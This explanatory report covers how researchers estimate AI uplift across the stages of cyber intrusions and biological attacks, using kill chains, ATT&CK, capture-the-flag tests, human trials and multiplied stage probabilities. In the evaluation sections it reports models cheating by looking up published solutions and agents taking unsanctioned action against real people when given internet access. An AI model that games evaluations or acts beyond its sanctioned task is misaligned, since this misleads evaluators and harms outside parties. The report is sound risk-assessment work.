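# Combining AI uplift across the stages of cyber intrusions and biological attacks

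## Attack stages, biological pathways and uplift

An attack chain is the set of stages that an attacker has to complete between the first preparations and the harm. Computer security specialists have long divided intrusions into stages such as choosing a target, getting into its network, finding the valuable data and taking it out. Writers on biological weapons similarly divide the path from a plan to an outbreak. Researchers who study the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) use both frameworks, but mostly test one stage at a time. For example, one team tests whether an AI model can find a flaw in a piece of software, while another tests whether people with a chatbot do better at a laboratory exercise than people without one. They are trying to measure uplift, the change that AI makes to an attacker's success, cost or number of attempts.

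Measuring how much AI helps with one stage of an attack does not show how much it helps with the whole attack. Better phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into opening a file or giving up a password) are of little use to a thief who cannot get the data out. Estimating the effect on a whole attack requires linking the stages, and the methods for doing so are further along for computer intrusions than for biological weapons.

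### The Lockheed Martin kill chain

The best-known stage model of an intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three employees of the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They borrowed the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, in which forces find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an enemy. The process is called a chain because a failure at any link interrupts all of it. The paper cites earlier stage models of physical attacks, including one for improvised bombs, which ran from the attackers' funding to the explosion, and a seven-step US Army account of how terrorists plan.

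Their own chain has seven stages, and an email that reached Lockheed Martin on 3 March 2009 shows what each one involves.

| Stage | What the attacker does | The email of 3 March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | The sender picked five recipients and copied a genuine PDF from the website of an aerospace institute |
| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a harmless-looking file | The sender hid an installer for a backdoor in a PDF |
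| Delivery | Gets the file to the target | The email carried the name of a real employee of the institute |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, usually through a software flaw | Opening the PDF would have run the code through a flaw that Adobe had not yet patched |
| Installation | Puts a lasting backdoor on the machine | The code would have installed the backdoor |
| Command and control | Opens a channel to the machine from outside | The backdoor would have contacted the attacker's server |
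| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | The attacker never got this far |

The table uses "would have" because Lockheed Martin's defenders stopped the first email. They then took the attachment apart and worked out what the later stages would have looked like, which gave them a list of things to watch for. A second email came the next day, with the same backdoor behind different bait. The third, on 23 March, was more advanced because it used a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about (a "zero-day"). The sender's name, recipients and bait were also new, but the attacker had kept the old backdoor and server and sent the message through an internet address from the second attempt. The defenders blocked it on delivery.

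The model was meant to correct a weakness in conventional incident response, which started only after a break-in, when the defender was already behind. Hutchins and colleagues argued that because an attacker must get through every stage, the defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of them, and that a defender who studies each failed attempt can force the attacker to change everything at once. Their case comes from their own employer, and all three attempts in it failed, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence of how often defenders manage this.

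It also has an unintended implication for AI. The value of an improvement at one stage depends on the other obstacles the attacker faces. By the third attempt the attacker had become much better at exploitation, but the attempt failed for unrelated reasons, so a better exploit from an AI model would not have helped. Against a defender who relied on patching alone, the same exploit might have been enough for the attack to succeed.

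### MITRE ATT&CK and the problem of order

Some intrusions do not fit the seven stages well. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intruder who was using valid credentials when Lockheed Martin found them in its network in 2011. Someone who can log in does not need a malicious attachment. The stages are also uneven, because the first six cover getting in and setting up a connection, while the last covers everything the intruder does afterwards.

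MITRE ATT&CK divides cyber intrusions more finely. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, began it as a tool for exercises on its own network, in which one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. MITRE published the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) define a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, persistence is the tactic of keeping a foothold in the network, and one technique for it is scheduling a task that restarts the attacker's program.

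*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed attempt so far to put numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks, uses these tactics as its stages. Its nine risk models, built for the research organisation SaferAI, are based on the 14 tactics that ATT&CK then had. Two tactics cover preparation (reconnaissance and resource development) and one covers entry (initial access). Most of the others are goals inside the network, among them running code, keeping a foothold, gaining higher privileges, evading defenses, stealing credentials and moving to other machines. The rest include collecting data, exfiltration (getting the data out) and impact. MITRE has since split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment, which makes 15 tactics (*Updates*, April 2026). It had earlier separated collection from exfiltration, and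 in 2019 it added impact to cover attacks that destroy or disrupt. The number of stages reflects these sensible editorial decisions and is not a fact about attacks.

ATT&CK's tactics also have no fixed order, although its matrix looks like a sequence from left to right. Murray and colleagues note that a real attacker can use the tactics in a different order, repeat some and skip others. For example, an intruder may need lateral movement, the step from one machine to the next, five times, and the later moves are probably easier once a method has worked.

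To model an attack as a chain, the SaferAI team kept only the tactics whose failure would end the attack. For each tactic, they asked experts for a single probability that the attacker succeeds every time the attack calls for it. Each tactic either succeeded or failed, and the attack succeeded only if every tactic did. They call this a first-order approximation. It leaves out partial success, such as stealing half of the data, and tactics that improve the attacker's chances without being strictly necessary.

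Paul Pols first published the Unified Kill Chain in 2017 as an attempt to join the two models. Its 18 phases keep the kill chain's progression from outside the network to the final objective and use ATT&CK's tactics to describe what happens inside. Attackers can skip or repeat phases. Most AI risk studies still use one of the two older models, but they don't all use the same one. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses the seven Lockheed Martin stages, so readers cannot compare its results with SaferAI's stage by stage.

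The record behind ATT&CK is more valuable for risk estimates than its list of tactics. MITRE draws most entries from public reports of real incidents, so an analyst who claims that attackers need a certain stage can check the claim against past attacks. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques, 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns in the part of ATT&CK that covers ordinary company networks.

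Strom and colleagues acknowledge that most of the incidents defenders discover never become public, and the ATT&CK catalogue leans towards skilled and persistent groups. The entry for a technique has fields for who has used it, how to detect it and how to counter it, but none for how often it works. An estimate can therefore take its stages from ATT&CK but needs another source for the probabilities.

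### A biological pathway in broad terms

A biological attack also has stages, and in broad categories they are:

- intent and planning, in which someone decides to attack and works out how;
- acquisition of an agent or of what is needed to make one;
- production;
- preparation for use;
- release;
- spread, if the agent passes from person to person.

This is one of several possible divisions, and none is standard. Preparation can count as part of production. Spread can count as a stage, or as part of the harm because the attacker has nothing more to do after the release. Other schemes are much coarser. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a general scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with only three terms: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. They also describe how Righetti estimates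 the chance of an epidemic from a single production skill and the number of science undergraduates who have it.

How broadly the stages are defined affects the estimate, and Murray and colleagues explain the trade-off in their methodology paper. Narrow stages are easier to judge and to match with a test. But to judge a narrow stage, an expert must imagine a particular route to it, and different experts imagine different routes, so the combined figures may describe no attack that could actually happen. Experts who judge a broad stage can disagree about the route and still be estimating the same thing.

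For intrusions, records of past incidents help to settle such questions, but no catalogue of observed attacks comparable to ATT&CK supports any division of the biological pathway. The same paper notes that the absence of biological attacks in recent years provides some information, because it sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies to the whole pathway, however, so it doesn't show whether would-be attackers gave up at planning, failed at production or never existed. Lockheed Martin's defenders could examine a failed intrusion to find the stage at which it stopped, but the absence of biological attacks provides no such evidence.

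### Baseline, uplift and end-to-end success

Uplift is measured against a baseline, which is the same attacker's success, cost or number of attempts without useful help from AI. The attacker must be the same because a tool that turns a hobbyist into a competent criminal may do nothing for a state agency. RAND, an American research institute, grades cyber operations on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, and the SaferAI models use this scale to describe attackers. The attacker in the baseline keeps every other tool, including search engines, textbooks and ready-made hacking software, so uplift is what AI adds to those.

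For intrusions, Murray and colleagues took the baseline mostly from statistics on the two or three years before their report, arguing that few attackers had yet benefited much from AI. ATT&CK's October 2026 release already includes a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. As such cases accumulate, recent incident data will become less suitable as a baseline for attacks without AI.

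The conditional success probability of a stage is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier stages will complete it. End-to-end success means completing every required stage in one attempt. In a hypothetical example, attackers attempt 100 intrusions, get into the network in 40, and steal the data in 10 of those 40. The conditional success probability of the theft is 25% (10 of 40), and the probability of end-to-end success is 10% (10 of 100).

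Now suppose that AI raises the number of successful entries from 40 to 60. The uplift at that stage is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5, and studies report it in both forms. If a quarter of the entries still end in theft, the number of successful thefts rises from 10 to 15. But the 20 additional intruders could not have got in on their own, and if they are also worse at the later stages, as they may be, fewer than 15 thefts will succeed. The number may instead be higher than 15 if the AI model also helps with the theft. Testing only the entry stage cannot show which of these will happen.

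Besides changing the chance that each attempt succeeds, AI can increase the number of attacks by drawing in new attackers or letting each one try more often. It can also increase the harm from each success, for instance by enabling a ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) to attack a large company instead of a small one. The SaferAI team uses "efficacy uplift" for a higher chance of success, "volume uplift" for more attacks and "target uplift" for the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly distinguish capability uplift, which puts sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

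Most tests of individual stages measure success at a task, and some measure time or cost. A model that wrote phishing emails no better than a person's but a hundred times faster would show no gain on a test of quality, even though it could multiply the number of attacks. Volume probably matters less for biological weapons, where attempts are rare, although a small rise in the number of capable people could matter a great deal. The most uncertain factor in the biological case is the harm from each successful attack, because an agent that spreads can hurt far more people than the release itself reaches.

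Multiplying the stage probabilities together, the obvious way to estimate uplift for a whole attack, can give the wrong answer, as the invented figures above show. Researchers can check an estimate for a cyber intrusion by having an AI model attempt the linked steps of the attack in a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. They can't check an estimate for a biological attack this way, because nobody can safely run one from beginning to end.

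## Measuring AI performance at one stage of an intrusion

Most tests of a single intrusion stage are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, where a participant can reach it only by breaking the target's security, and submitting the right string solves the task. These tasks let evaluators measure an AI model's performance at the stage very precisely. That precision doesn't extend to uplift, which also depends on how well the attacker would have done without the model.

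### A capture-the-flag test, step by step

In a hypothetical task, the target is a small web server with a faulty login page, and the flag is in its customer database. The evaluator builds the server inside a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer and starts from a saved copy. The evaluator tells the AI model to find the flag and gives it tools, usually a command line with common security software. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the output. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

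The agent scans the server, tries something, reads the error message and tries something else. It stops when it submits a flag or reaches the limit evaluators set on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A script then checks whether the submitted flag matches the real one. If a stage doesn't involve stealing a secret, the script can check for a change in the system instead, such as a new administrator account. The evaluators then delete the container, start a fresh copy and run the test again.

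Automatic scoring avoids the risk that a human grader will give credit for a plausible plan that would have failed, but models can still cheat. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that some models had looked up published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks online. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI staff therefore review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish. A failed run also shows little about a model's skill if the model refused the task or its tools were faulty. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports both problems in a review of 6,390 transcripts.

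Because of the exact reset, every run starts from the same machine, so differences between two models' scores come from the models and from chance. Without the reset, a model can benefit from another model's earlier work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the target. A score from such a run would partly reflect the earlier model's work.

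Repeating a test costs little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports costs from $0.28 per task for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro to $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that the compared models solved every time.

The agent also performs the real task. The container can have a real flaw, and an attack that works there should work on any unprotected computer with the same flaw. Researchers who study biological weapons, by contrast, have to test people on harmless substitutes. Isolating the container keeps the attack away from other people's computers, but evaluators don't always want complete isolation. In a 2026 exercise, AISI left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. The agents then took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

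### What 10 and 200 runs can establish

Suppose that an agent solves a task with the same probability *p* on every run, and that the runs don't influence one another. The chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs then follows the binomial formula:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs succeed. The evaluator observes only the number of successes and must estimate *p* from it. The table gives 95% intervals, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95 times in 100.

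| | 10 runs | 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Range for *p* if 60% of the runs succeed | 26% to 88% | 53% to 67% |
| Range for *p* if no run succeeds | 0% to 31% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Chance of seeing no success at all if *p* is 5% | 60% | less than 0.01% |

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 runs, the evaluator knows that it can do the task, but not whether it usually succeeds. With 120 successes in 200 runs, the range of plausible success rates is only 14 percentage points wide. The range narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so 20 times as many runs make it between four and five times narrower.

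The extra runs matter most for rare successes. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts will more often than not fail 10 runs in a row, and the evaluator may conclude that it can't do the task. A criminal who can run the agent hundreds of times against different targets might be content with one success in 20.

Repeating one task more times doesn't show how well the agent would do on other tasks. Running it 200 times against one faulty login page gives a precise success rate for that page, but attackers will meet others. Splitting the same 200 runs across 40 different pages, five on each, would give a better estimate for the stage, although the rate for any single page would be imprecise. AISI mostly uses this second approach. Its comparison of open-weight models made five attempts at each of 70 tasks. It has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests whose results are still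 uncertain and stops those whose estimates have settled.

### AISI's narrow task suite

AISI's narrow cyber suite is a collection of tasks that each test one skill. By July 2026, the suite had 96 tasks, covering skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the suite to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, which AISI sets at 80%. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates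 for the rest. It limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results for old and new models are comparable.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before they answer) came out. Over a year, the horizon grows almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. AISI fitted the trend to a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models on software tasks, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

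Two newer models then did better than either trend predicted and reached the limit of what the suite can measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap. To calculate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, AISI needs tasks that the model fails reasonably often, and it had almost none left. Without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. With the cap, AISI can calculate one, but it understates what an attacker with a bigger budget could do. AISI leaves open whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

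By October 2026 AISI's blog listed no newer time-horizon estimate, but other results support the same conclusion. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), which allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder tasks, the model solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising the token cap changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports success-rate gains of up to 25 percent, with newer models benefiting most, so a fixed cap underestimates new models more than old ones.

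The July comparison looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of them, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026 and did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so attackers may get a capability without its restrictions a few months after it first appears.

Harder tests can still distinguish between the newest models. The security company Irregular uses a suite of 226 challenges built on real systems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

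A time horizon is less useful for estimating a whole attack than the task results used to calculate it. It averages over several skills, so an analyst who needs the probability of success at one stage has to use the results from tasks that resemble that stage. There may be only a few such tasks. Of the 70 tasks in the July comparison, eight were at expert level, which AISI defines as needing ten or more years of experience.

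### Capability and uplift

A solve rate measures an agent's capability on a task. Uplift is the difference between the results with and without AI, and a test of the agent alone provides only one of them.

An agent's solve rate alone doesn't measure how much it helps attackers, because that also depends on how well they do without it. Suppose an agent solves 70% of a set of tasks. If criminals with ready-made hacking software already solve 70% of them, the agent may save them time, but it doesn't raise their success rate. If they solve only 5%, the agent could raise their success rate substantially.

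Some studies of people using AI have no comparison group either. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate without hacking experience who used an AI agent to try to match results from a national competition. Such a case can show how a beginner works with an agent, but not how far the same student would have got with a search engine instead.

### Human trials with a comparison group

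*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial at Meta that compared people's hacking performance with and without an AI chatbot. The participants were 62 employees, half of them specialists in offensive security and half with other technical backgrounds. Each had an hour to attack a practice machine with ordinary tools such as search engines, then an hour to attack a different machine of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed.

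With the model, non-specialists completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. Specialists completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. No non-specialist finished all the phases, with or without the model.

Because everyone worked without the model first, any benefit from the model can't be separated from what people had learned in the previous hour. Some also had less time in the second hour because the session overlapped with their meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could detect only large effects. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3 405B is more than two years old.

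*Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French engineering school EURECOM, summarises a study of reverse engineering with 24 novices and 24 experts. Novices with AI help understood the programs about as well as experts. AI helped most with first summaries of unfamiliar code, but its false alarms made people worse at finding vulnerabilities. A single uplift figure for "reverse engineering" would hide this difference between tasks.

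AISI commissioned the largest of these trials from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 157 people to work with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group used leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants were novices and people with more technical experience, and they attempted three attack chains made up of linked questions.

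Most differences in completion were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, but helped less with the later steps.

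Suppose a trial has 40 novices attempt one stage of an intrusion without AI and another 40 attempt it with AI, and 30% of the first group and 48% of the second finish. The 18-point difference would be a large effect if it were real, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 39 points, so the trial can't establish whether AI helped. An evaluator can narrow such an interval for an AI agent by running it another 200 times overnight, but a trial with people needs hundreds of new participants.

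Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though this result wasn't statistically significant either. It is also hard to interpret because it excludes people who didn't finish. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain could be larger. Safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Attackers using an open-weight model without safeguards wouldn't lose that time.

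The trial was soon outdated. Sperisen and colleagues, from the same RAND team, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours. Claude Code's instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung.

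This second study measures the agent's capability rather than uplift, because the researchers didn't recruit novices and give half of them the agent. But the first trial had already shown how people do on these challenges without AI, and almost all of them failed the harder ones. The uplift would be small only if novices had great difficulty installing and starting Claude Code. For these tasks, the two RAND studies together are better evidence of uplift than either is alone. They also show that a null result for a chatbot can be out of date within months if agents replace chatbots.

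### Stages that the tests cover poorly

Capture-the-flag tasks suit stages in which the attacker targets a machine, which testers can reset between attempts. Social engineering, in which the attacker tricks a person, is harder to test because someone who has fallen for one test email will read the next one differently.

Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by having an AI model play the victim in 250 test cases for each model they tested. An automatic grader scored how persuasive the attacking model was, and its scores correlated closely (0.89) with those of four human raters on a small sample. Both the grader and the raters judged how persuasive the messages seemed, so their agreement doesn't show that a real employee would have opened the attachment. Wan and colleagues also note that simulated victims may not behave like real people.

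Long-term persistence is hard to measure because an intruder may need to keep a foothold for weeks while the victim installs updates, changes passwords and replaces computers. A test lasting a few hours can show that an agent installed a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work a month later.

Most tests also lack active defenders. Even the larger simulated networks that AISI uses have none, and an agent there faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Trying everything at once may solve the task, but it might get a real intruder noticed within minutes.

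Some contests do include opponents. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested agents in matches where each side attacks the other's machines and protects its own. Success rates were 20–40%, compared with about 70% on security knowledge questions. The gap can't all be due to the opponents, because answering questions is a different task from breaking into a computer. The models are also now at least a year old. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but warn that they are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. This dependence would reintroduce some of the uncertainty that a fixed, resettable target removes.

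### The criticism by Lukošiūtė and Swanda

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that better tests of this kind would still not be enough to assess risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the damage. A benchmark covers the hazard and only part of the frequency estimate, by testing whether the model can do the job. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the model. That depends on factors such as how much money it saves them, how far it lets them scale up and whether they can use it without special skills.

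Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. AI models wrote good phishing emails early on, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. An industry group's count fell sharply that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck, though they concede that attackers may have been slow to adopt the tools.

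Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading 2024 models on 100 technical questions of the sort an attacker might ask a chatbot. The models answered at least 90% of the questions, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. The researchers rated the danger as moderate, lower than the scores alone might suggest, because the help sped up known techniques without letting complete novices carry out a whole attack. None of the questions covers initial access or lateral movement, partly because a useful question about initial access depends on the exact target.

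Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves set out the evaluators' best reply, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will take up, so broad testing works as an early warning of what may become a threat. They accept that any risk framework will miss things, but answer that researchers with limited time still have to choose what to study. Evaluators have accepted part of the criticism. AISI calls its tests an imperfect measure of real-world impact, and it commissioned the RAND trial, which included the sort of comparison without AI that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for. The data they wanted on real attackers has also started to appear. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), at Anthropic, matched the activity of 832 accounts to ATT&CK.

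The case for early warning looks stronger than it did in early 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote then that agents often took "immense skill" to build, and that attackers might adopt them more widely if this changed. The RAND retest suggests that it has, at least for attacks on undefended machines. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's central objection still holds, because a solve rate doesn't measure how many attackers will use a model or what damage they will do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that such models are safe, since developers usually release them with filters against dangerous requests and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

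## Multiplying stage probabilities into an attack estimate

In their nine SaferAI models (December 2025), Murray and colleagues combine the stage probabilities with the number of attackers and the damage they do. Each model multiplies four quantities:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to a top state agency that steals missile designs. Ransomware and power-grid sabotage each have two models, one for small victims and one for large, to show whether AI helps attackers move up to bigger targets. Murray and colleagues measure harm as economic damage in US dollars in every scenario, even espionage, where much of the loss may be military. In their methodology paper, they explain that they estimate probabilities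 rather than add up attackers' costs, as other researchers do, because probabilities may suit more kinds of risk.

### A worked example

If every stage is necessary, the probability that an attack succeeds is a product of conditional success probabilities:

*P*(attack) = *P*(stage 1) × *P*(stage 2 | stage 1) × *P*(stage 3 | stages 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is a basic rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the stages influence one another.

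Take an invented attack with five stages, three of which become easier with AI.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Factor | Share of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Execution (running code) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 28% |
| Privilege escalation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Lateral movement | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 22% |
| Exfiltration | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0% |
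| Whole attack | 5.0% | 11.3% | 2.25 | 100% |

Without AI, four of the five stages succeed at least half the time, but only one attempt in 20 gets through all five. With AI, about one in nine does. The uplift for the whole attack is the product of the stage factors, 1.50 × 1.25 × 1.20 = 2.25.

AI adds 15 percentage points to the success rates of both initial access and execution, but initial access starts from a lower baseline, so the same gain multiplies its success rate by more. If a study reports only the gain in percentage points, an analyst also needs the baseline to calculate the effect on the whole attack.

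Dividing the credit between stages in percentage points is awkward because the answer depends on which improvement comes first. If AI helped only with initial access, the success rate of the whole attack would rise by 2.5 points, from 5.0% to 7.6%. If AI already helped with execution and lateral movement, adding the same help with initial access would raise it by 3.8 points. Logarithms remove this dependence on order because they turn a product into a sum. The natural logarithm of the total uplift factor, 2.25, is 0.81, and that of the initial access factor, 1.50, is 0.41, so initial access accounts for half of the uplift in either order.

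Murray and colleagues divide the uplift in their own models the same way. They start from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. When the factors multiply and the analyst works with logarithms, each factor's contribution is the same in every order, so the method reduces to the calculation above.

A stage's share of the uplift is a poor guide to where defenders should spend money. Privilege escalation has a share of zero in the example, but a defender who halves its success rate halves the success rate of the whole attack.

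The number of attempts is another factor to multiply in. Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year without AI, and AI raises this to 25 groups making 56 attempts each. Attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,400, a factor of 1.4, and expected successful attacks rise from 50 to 159. The total uplift is 2.25 × 1.4 = 3.15, and the extra attempts account for 29% of it on a logarithmic scale. This calculation assumes that the five new groups are as capable as the original 20.

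### Several techniques for one stage

An attacker may have more than one technique for a stage. Murray and colleagues use three rules to combine them. Under AND, every technique must work. Under OR, one is enough, and the attacker can try them all. Under CHOICE, one is enough, but the attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim.

Suppose that one technique works with probability 0.5 and another with 0.4, independently of each other, and that AI raises the 0.4 to 0.6.

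| Rule | Calculation without AI | Without AI | With AI | Uplift for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| OR | 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| CHOICE, if the attacker picks the better technique | the larger of 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

AI makes the technique 1.5 times as likely to work in all three cases, but it makes the whole stage 1.5 times as likely to succeed only under AND. A test of a single technique can therefore overstate the uplift for a stage that attackers have other ways to complete.

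The OR calculation is also valid only if the two techniques succeed or fail independently. If a careful IT department stops both and a careless one stops neither, a second technique adds little, and the true probability without AI could be as low as 0.5.

The SaferAI team splits a tactic into techniques only if the split is likely to improve the estimate, for instance because AI helps with one technique more than another. For state attackers, whose methods are often unknown, it usually estimates the tactic as a whole. The team considered attack trees, which map every route through a particular network, but there was too little data on individual networks, and the trees required too many probabilities for experts to estimate.

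### The small-company ransomware model

Murray and colleagues publish one baseline model in full. Its attackers are a group of about ten people with around $1 million, at the third of RAND's five levels. They rent ransomware from a larger gang, break in through an unpatched web application, copy the victim's data and then lock its files. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

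| Stage | Best estimate without AI | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | fixed |
| Resource development | 100% | fixed |
| Initial access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
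| Impact (locking files, disabling backups) | 80% | 60–90% |

The product of the best estimates is 6.4%. The team does not multiply this by the 30% chance that the victim pays, because a victim who refuses still has to rebuild its systems.

It sets the success probability of the two preparation stages to 100% because a group that finds no vulnerable company or has no tools never launches an attempt. Such failures reduce the number of attempts instead. But AI may also improve the quality of preparation, and experts have to remember to include any benefit from this in their estimates for later stages. Similarly, the team doesn't make defense evasion a separate stage, because the attacker's skill at hiding already affects whether the other stages succeed.

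The stage probabilities are largely judgements informed by loosely related statistics. For lateral movement, the team found that one security company spotted 44% of ransomware attacks at that stage, and that 34% of UK companies keep a backup that is physically cut off from the internet. Neither number measures how often lateral movement succeeds, which the team put at 65%. For privilege escalation, the team chose 70% with a wide range, citing the lack of good statistics.

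The team estimates the number of attackers by narrowing down a larger pool. It starts with about 700 ransomware affiliates (groups and individuals who rent the software), assumes that 200 are ten-person groups, and estimates that 80 of those target companies of this size. It then assumes that 40% of the 80 both steal and lock data, which leaves 32, and that 29% of the 32 break in through software flaws. That gives roughly ten groups, with a range from one to 40.

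The team found no direct data on how many attempts each group makes, so it made three rough estimates. The group's working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year. Known numbers of successful attacks suggest 350, and the number of ransoms needed to keep the group motivated suggests 400. The team chose 200. The two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, so they aren't independent of the stage probabilities. With a lower success rate, the same number of successful attacks would imply more attempts.

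A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom (30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average). The total is then:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × about $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

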